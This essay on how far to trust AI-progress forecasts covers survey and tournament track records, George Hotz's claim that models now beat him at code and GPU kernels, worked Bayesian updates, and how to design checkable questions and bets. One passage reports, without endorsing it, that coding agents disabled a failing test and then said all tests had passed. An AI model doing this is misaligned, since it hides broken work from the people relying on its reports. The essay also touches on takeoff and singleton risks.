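The survey's respondents predicted benchmark scores much more accurately than the 2022 tournament's participants had, though they were looking only one year ahead. Like *AI 2027*, they overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, so that error was probably not unique to the AI Futures Project. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. But many of them had also assumed that revenue would double or triple during the year, and it grew about 4.8-fold.

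The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI, which assigns these ratings itself, raised all three. That gives the forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped that category in April.

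### How much a record is worth

The forecasters' records are short, so luck can affect their scores. Only 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers by the time the Institute graded it, and only some of those concerned AI. If a forecaster answers 70% to every question, and 70% of such events do happen in the long run, the forecaster still has about a 15% chance of scoring worse over ten questions than someone who always answers 50%. Over a hundred questions, the chance falls to about 1%.

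Even that calculation assumes the questions are independent, but questions about AI are not, because one better training method can raise scores on mathematics, exams and coding together. The superforecasters' four bad scores on AI may therefore reflect one mistake, underestimating language models. The November forecasts are not independent either, since many people changed their dates after reading the same METR report.

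Skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-run risk, so it can't be used to decide whose long-run views to trust. In the AI 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Cotra, who came third of the 421, decided within about two months that her January 2026 forecast for METR's horizons was much too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster said that the Millennium question "didn't feel harder to forecast" than the others, so how hard a question feels is apparently a poor guide to how badly people will miss it.

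The same problem limits the evidence from *AI 2027*. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that the scenario is two stories: in the first, progress continues fairly normally until early 2027, and in the second, AI suddenly takes over most office work. Nearly everything its authors have graded belongs to the first story. Second Thoughts similarly argued that people who expect a takeoff and people who don't predict much the same things for the period before very powerful AI arrives. Lifland disagreed and expects plenty of evidence before then, though he worries that people won't revise their views in response. One example is the pace of AI research inside companies, which is a better test of the second story than any benchmark score.

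Individual forecasters in the tournament, including the superforecasters, failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. For a benchmark score or a time horizon a year from now, a reader should therefore start from the trend and ask anyone who departs from it for a reason. Extending the trend doesn't help predict a takeoff, which is by definition a break in the trend.

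Since 2022, forecasts about tasks with a clear score have mostly given dates that were too late, with SWE-bench Verified as the main exception. Forecasts that AI would take over whole kinds of human work have mostly been too early, from Simon's in 1965 to the headline about Cherny's forecast. This pattern fits the difference between work that a machine can check and work that it can't, but it rests on a handful of cases. The error on revenue, however, suggests that even optimists can underestimate how useful AI will be.

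Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, so this major forecast can be checked very soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of it coming true at about 6%. Redwood also proposed a more precise definition of powerful AI, because Anthropic's wording left too much room for argument about whether the prediction had come true.

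## One claim worked through from post to probability

On 30 November 2026 the programmer George Hotz, who writes online as geohot, published *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (geohot, 2026). Hotz became famous for unlocking the first iPhone. He now develops tinygrad, a machine learning library, so he is well placed to judge code that has to run fast on AI chips. To decide what his post implies about engineers or takeoff, a reader has to separate what he saw from what he concluded, then work out how far the post should change their mind.

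### What Hotz saw

Hotz writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model he has seen beat him at writing small blocks of code. He also gave several models the first week's assignment from a course on machine learning compilers. Astra was the only one to pass every hidden test, and its code was a third as long as that of the Opus, Kimi and GLM models. This result only compares the models with each other. Hotz doesn't mention doing the assignment himself, so his claim that Astra beat him depends on his opinion of the code.

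His report about GPU kernels is more impressive because they are his speciality. He writes that Google's Gemini Neon is the first model that can outperform him at writing them. The model was still writing kernels for tinygrad when he posted, and he links to the public page for that work, so other engineers can time the results. But he gives no timings, and doesn't say how many attempts the model needed or how long the work would have taken him.

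Finally, Hotz had Claude Fable 5.2 direct a group of Opus models to build a server for one of his projects. They tuned it against benchmarks until it performed better than anything he could make, "at least with any sort of time control". In chess, a time control limits how long players can think, so Hotz is claiming that the agents would beat him in a fixed time. He leaves open whether he could catch up with a few more weeks.

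All three jobs came with an automatic score, which is where one would expect AI to pass an expert first.

### What he believed before

An admission from a sceptic is usually stronger evidence than praise from an enthusiast, and Hotz was a sceptic in May. The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be one of the most costly* describes a post in which he concluded, after six months of testing, that language models would never really be able to code. Before that, he had called OpenAI's o1-preview the first model that could program at all. By July, in *I love LLMs, I hate hype* (geohot, 2026), he thought he might have been "a little harsh" and was getting some benefit from the models.

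In November he explains that he had expected progress to level off because companies train models on mediocre data, which he thought would produce mediocre models. He now calls that reasoning "dumb". He has gone from optimism to scepticism and back, so his latest change of mind is less surprising than it would be in someone who had always been sceptical. I trust his account of what the models did much more than his view of where AI is going.

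These results make him take AI safety more seriously and make him more afraid of recursive self-improvement and of a "singleton", a single power that dominates everyone else. He already had both fears on 17 November, when he wrote in *My Empire of Dirt* (geohot, 2026) that he expected these developments to end in a world war.

They also leave his old argument against a sudden takeoff mostly intact. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), posted in July, he pointed out that making a chip takes three months and that people are hardly the cause of the delay, which faster kernels don't change. His November post partly answers this argument by saying that existing software wastes so much computing power that far better software on today's chips could be a "powder keg". That is a reason to expect a burst of gains, but he doesn't estimate how big it would be or argue that it would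 sustain itself.

### The claims, one at a time

| Claim | Hotz's grounds | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Astra writes better small blocks of code than he does | His reading of its code | Engineers compare both without knowing who wrote which |
| Gemini Neon writes better GPU kernels than he does | His experience with tinygrad | A timed contest |
| Agents built a better server than he could in the same time | Benchmarks whose results he doesn't give | Hotz builds one under the same limit |
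| He will have a local model "clearly smarter" than him in a year or two | His general expectation | Nothing, until he says how to measure "smarter" |
| AI could give one group a decisive advantage | The inefficiency of existing software | No test within a year |

Hotz doesn't claim that AI has passed engineers in general or that a takeoff has begun. Readers add those conclusions, and headlines encourage them. *越狱iPhone第一人霍兹：AI编程已超过我* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news story, says in its title that AI programming has surpassed him, but its text limits this to some programming tasks and notes that he relied on personal tests, not an independent benchmark.

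### A question about kernels

A question about kernels that readers could grade might be, "By 30 June 2027, will an AI system write a faster kernel than all five named experts on at least eight of ten new problems, if each side gets eight hours per problem?"

The judge should be an organisation that sells neither AI nor chips. It would name the experts in advance, ideally including Hotz, and choose unpublished problems. The experts could use their normal tools except language models. Running the AI could cost no more than an expert earns in eight hours, so that a company couldn't win by running thousands of copies. The judge would time every kernel on its own machines and check the answers on data that neither side had seen, which should catch the kind of shortcut that embarrassed Sakana. If nobody holds the contest, the question is void.

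Requiring eight wins out of ten makes it less likely that an AI passes by luck. An AI with an even chance of winning each problem would win six or more about 38% of the time, but eight or more only about 5% of the time.

This is a harder test than the one Hotz describes, because he compared Gemini Neon with one expert and the contest has five. It would not measure how well experts do when they use AI themselves, which would require a separate contest.

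### A question about the Automated Coder

The claim about replacing engineers could become the question "Will a leading AI company reach the Automated Coder milestone by 30 November 2027?" A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody could judge whether that had happened, even though the question has a date and what looks like a threshold.

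A reader of the AI Futures Project's April update objected that this is "a purely hypothetical decision that no company actually faces". Near the threshold, either choice would badly damage the company, so even watching a company choose would not settle which was worse. Someone who was evidently one of the Project's forecasters replied, conceding the weaknesses and asking for a better idea, since the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse.

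The forecasters disagree about the time horizon such an AI would need. In the same discussion, Lifland said Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder to need an 80% time horizon of one year, while Lifland's own median was 125 years. In the Project's model, that difference alone moved the date by 14 months.

On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a similar milestone for AI research. She calls it parity, the point at which losing the AI would slow research more than losing all the people. Her comparison with farming shows why dependence on AI is poor evidence of parity. Without machines, harvests might fall by well over 90%, but without people they would fall to nothing. Engineers who refuse to work without AI may depend on it the way farmers depend on tractors. She also warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the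 median forecast.

Putting a judge inside the company doesn't guarantee agreement either, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the company's early warning threshold showed.

Another reader suggested watching for when a company's spending on AI approaches its engineers' salaries. Both amounts can be measured, but their ratio depends on prices. If the price of AI halves and engineers use the same amount, spending falls even though the AI is just as useful. An AI company also sets the price it charges itself. Lifland and colleagues tried revenue as an indicator after finding that it grew about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it measures coding ability less directly, and they give uplift more weight.

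A better substitute would build on the 46% success rate OpenAI published for unaided agents on research tasks lasting two to four hours. The question could be whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google will publish a rate of at least 90% on such tasks by 30 November 2027. The tasks would have to be drawn at random from everything the company's technical staff did in a given month, and an outside evaluator would have to confirm the sample and the marking.

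The random sample matters because staff currently choose which tasks to hand over to AI. If no company publishes a qualifying result, the answer is no, so forecasters have to consider whether companies will keep results secret as well as whether the AI is able to pass. An AI could also pass and still fail at projects lasting months, so a yes would be only moderate evidence for an Automated Coder. A published score of 60% in late 2027 would be strong evidence against one at that company, because an AI that can replace all the coders should be able to complete tasks that take an afternoon.

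### From 30% to 39%

How much should Hotz's post change someone's estimate that a company will reach the Automated Coder milestone by 30 November 2027? This calculation starts with a prior of 30%, and all the probabilities in it are illustrative.

That prior is close to what some forecasters believed in August. Lifland and colleagues each published the dates by which they gave the milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Drawing straight lines between those dates gives about 50% for Kokotajlo, 27% for Halstead and 17% for Lifland, an average of 31%. Their forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, so someone who expects a deliberate slowdown would start with a lower prior.

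Suppose a post like Hotz's has a probability of 0.9 if the milestone is less than a year away, and 0.6 if it isn't. The second number is high because AI has been winning contests with automatic scores for some time, and would probably write excellent kernels in 2026 even if the Automated Coder were five years off. Then:

old odds = 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43

likelihood ratio = 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

new odds = 0.43 × 1.5 = 0.64

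new probability = 0.64 / 1.64 = 39%

The post is much stronger evidence for the claim about kernels. If AI would lose the contest against five experts, Hotz would be less likely to find himself beaten, so the second probability might be 0.3 instead of 0.6. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises the same 30% prior to 56%. People who treat the post as equally strong evidence for both claims are mistaken, even if they judge Hotz's honesty and skill correctly.

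On the same numbers, silence from Hotz would have moved the estimate more than his post did. If he had tried these models and not been impressed, the ratio would have been 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and the estimate for the Automated Coder would have fallen from 30% to about 10%. Raising the estimate to 39% now makes sense only for someone who would have lowered it that much if he had stayed silent.

### Ten posts after one release

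Suppose ten well-known engineers write similar posts in the week after a new model comes out. Multiplying by 1.5 ten times gives a ratio of 58, which takes the estimate from 30% to 96%. The new estimate is badly wrong because all ten posts have the same cause.

Suppose engineers write such a post with probability 0.9 if the new model really is excellent at small, checkable jobs, and with probability 0.15 if it isn't. Suppose also that the model is certain to be excellent at them if the Automated Coder is less than a year away, and has a 60% chance of being excellent if not. For one post, these assumptions give the same 0.9 and 0.6 as before, and so the same 39% estimate that the Automated Coder is less than a year away. A second post raises the estimate to 41%. The other eight raise it only to 42%, because two posts already make it nearly certain that the model is excellent at such jobs.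 More posts about kernels can't reduce the remaining uncertainty, which is about what that excellence implies for the rest of engineering.

News coverage can make one observation look like several. Fifteen minutes after the 凤凰网 story appeared, a financial site reprinted it as *iPhone越狱第一人霍兹：AI编程已超过我 梁文锋或成时代英雄* (东方财富网, 2026). Neither story reports any test beyond those Hotz ran.

Experts' changes of mind can overlap in the same way. METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the earlier dates that Lifland and colleagues gave in November. Patel (2026) also cites it in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* to explain why he now expects superintelligence by 2030, when he would recently have said it was at least the better part of a decade away. He gives other reasons, such as AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check, but he also thanks Thomas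 Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working on parts of the essay with him. A reader who has already taken METR's assessment into account should give little extra weight to each person who was convinced by it.

Selection weakens the evidence further. Most people who read Hotz's post saw it because it spread, not because they had decided in advance to see what he would say. With so many engineers trying new models, some post of this kind was almost bound to spread. If the chance of seeing one was 0.99 with the Automated Coder close and 0.95 otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 1.04, and seeing one raises a probability of 30% to 31%.

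People also share posts about failures selectively, favoring the memorable ones. Hotz's May post had a memorable prediction of disaster and an example in which models disabled a failing test and then reported that all the tests had passed. Few people share a post saying that an agent fixed four bugs out of six, as it did last week. If agents do a million jobs a day, a 1% failure rate would give people 10,000 failures a day to write about, and a 10% rate would give them 100,000. Either is more than anyone could read about, so a reader can't tell from the posts which rate is closer to the truth.

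Reading equal numbers of accounts of triumphs and disasters doesn't fix this, since both are unusual cases. It would help more to choose ten engineers before a model comes out and ask all of them, a month later, what it did on their last five jobs.

### Whether the prior or the evidence matters more

| Prior | After a ratio of 1.5 | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 14% | 34% |
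| 10% | 14% | 25% | 53% |
| 30% | 39% | 56% | 81% |
| 60% | 69% | 82% | 94% |

For a post like Hotz's, the prior matters more than the likelihood ratio. For someone who starts at 30%, doubling the ratio from 1.5 to 3 raises the final probability from 39% to 56%. Changing the prior from 10% to 60%, with the ratio fixed at 1.5, raises it from 14% to 69%.

This is why people can read the same post, agree about what it means and still disagree about takeoff. Moving Lifland's August estimate of about 17% to Kokotajlo's 50% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about five. A single demonstration seldom provides evidence nearly that strong for a claim about replacing engineers, but a large rise in success rates on a random sample of company work might.

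Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, and people can choose them to get the answer they want. The calculation is still useful because they have to state how likely the post would have been if they were wrong, which few people who share such posts consider.

### From a probability to a bet

Two people who disagree can use their estimates to set up a bet. Suppose a believer gives the AI a 56% chance in the kernel contest and a sceptic gives it 30%. If they set the odds at the midpoint, 43%, the believer puts up $43, the sceptic puts up $57, and the winner takes the $100. Each expects to gain $13 by their own estimate.

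In July, Hotz mocked people who expect a flash of light in the sky after which everything has changed, and wrote "I'll bet you everything I have that this doesn't happen". Nobody could accept the bet as he wrote it. He named no judge, and without an end date he could never win. If he lost, the winner might have no use for the money. A bet about a catastrophe works better if the sceptic pays the believer at the start and the believer repays more later if the world is still running normally. They still have to agree on what counts as normal.

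Cotra's January forecast of METR's time horizon gave a number and a date, but the time horizon was hard to measure precisely enough to check it. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covered all three numbers. A measurement with that much uncertainty could not have shown whether the result was near the bottom or the top of her range.

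METR then changed the tasks in November. If Cotra had bet money on passing 24 hours, she would seem to have won, since the new figure is about a work week. But the other side could have argued that only the January tasks counted, and measurements that long are unreliable on those tasks. Cotra also now works for METR, which would settle the bet. People betting on the same question should agree on the set of tasks, whether the central estimate decides the bet, and who outside METR will rule on what happens if METR replaces the tasks before the year ends.
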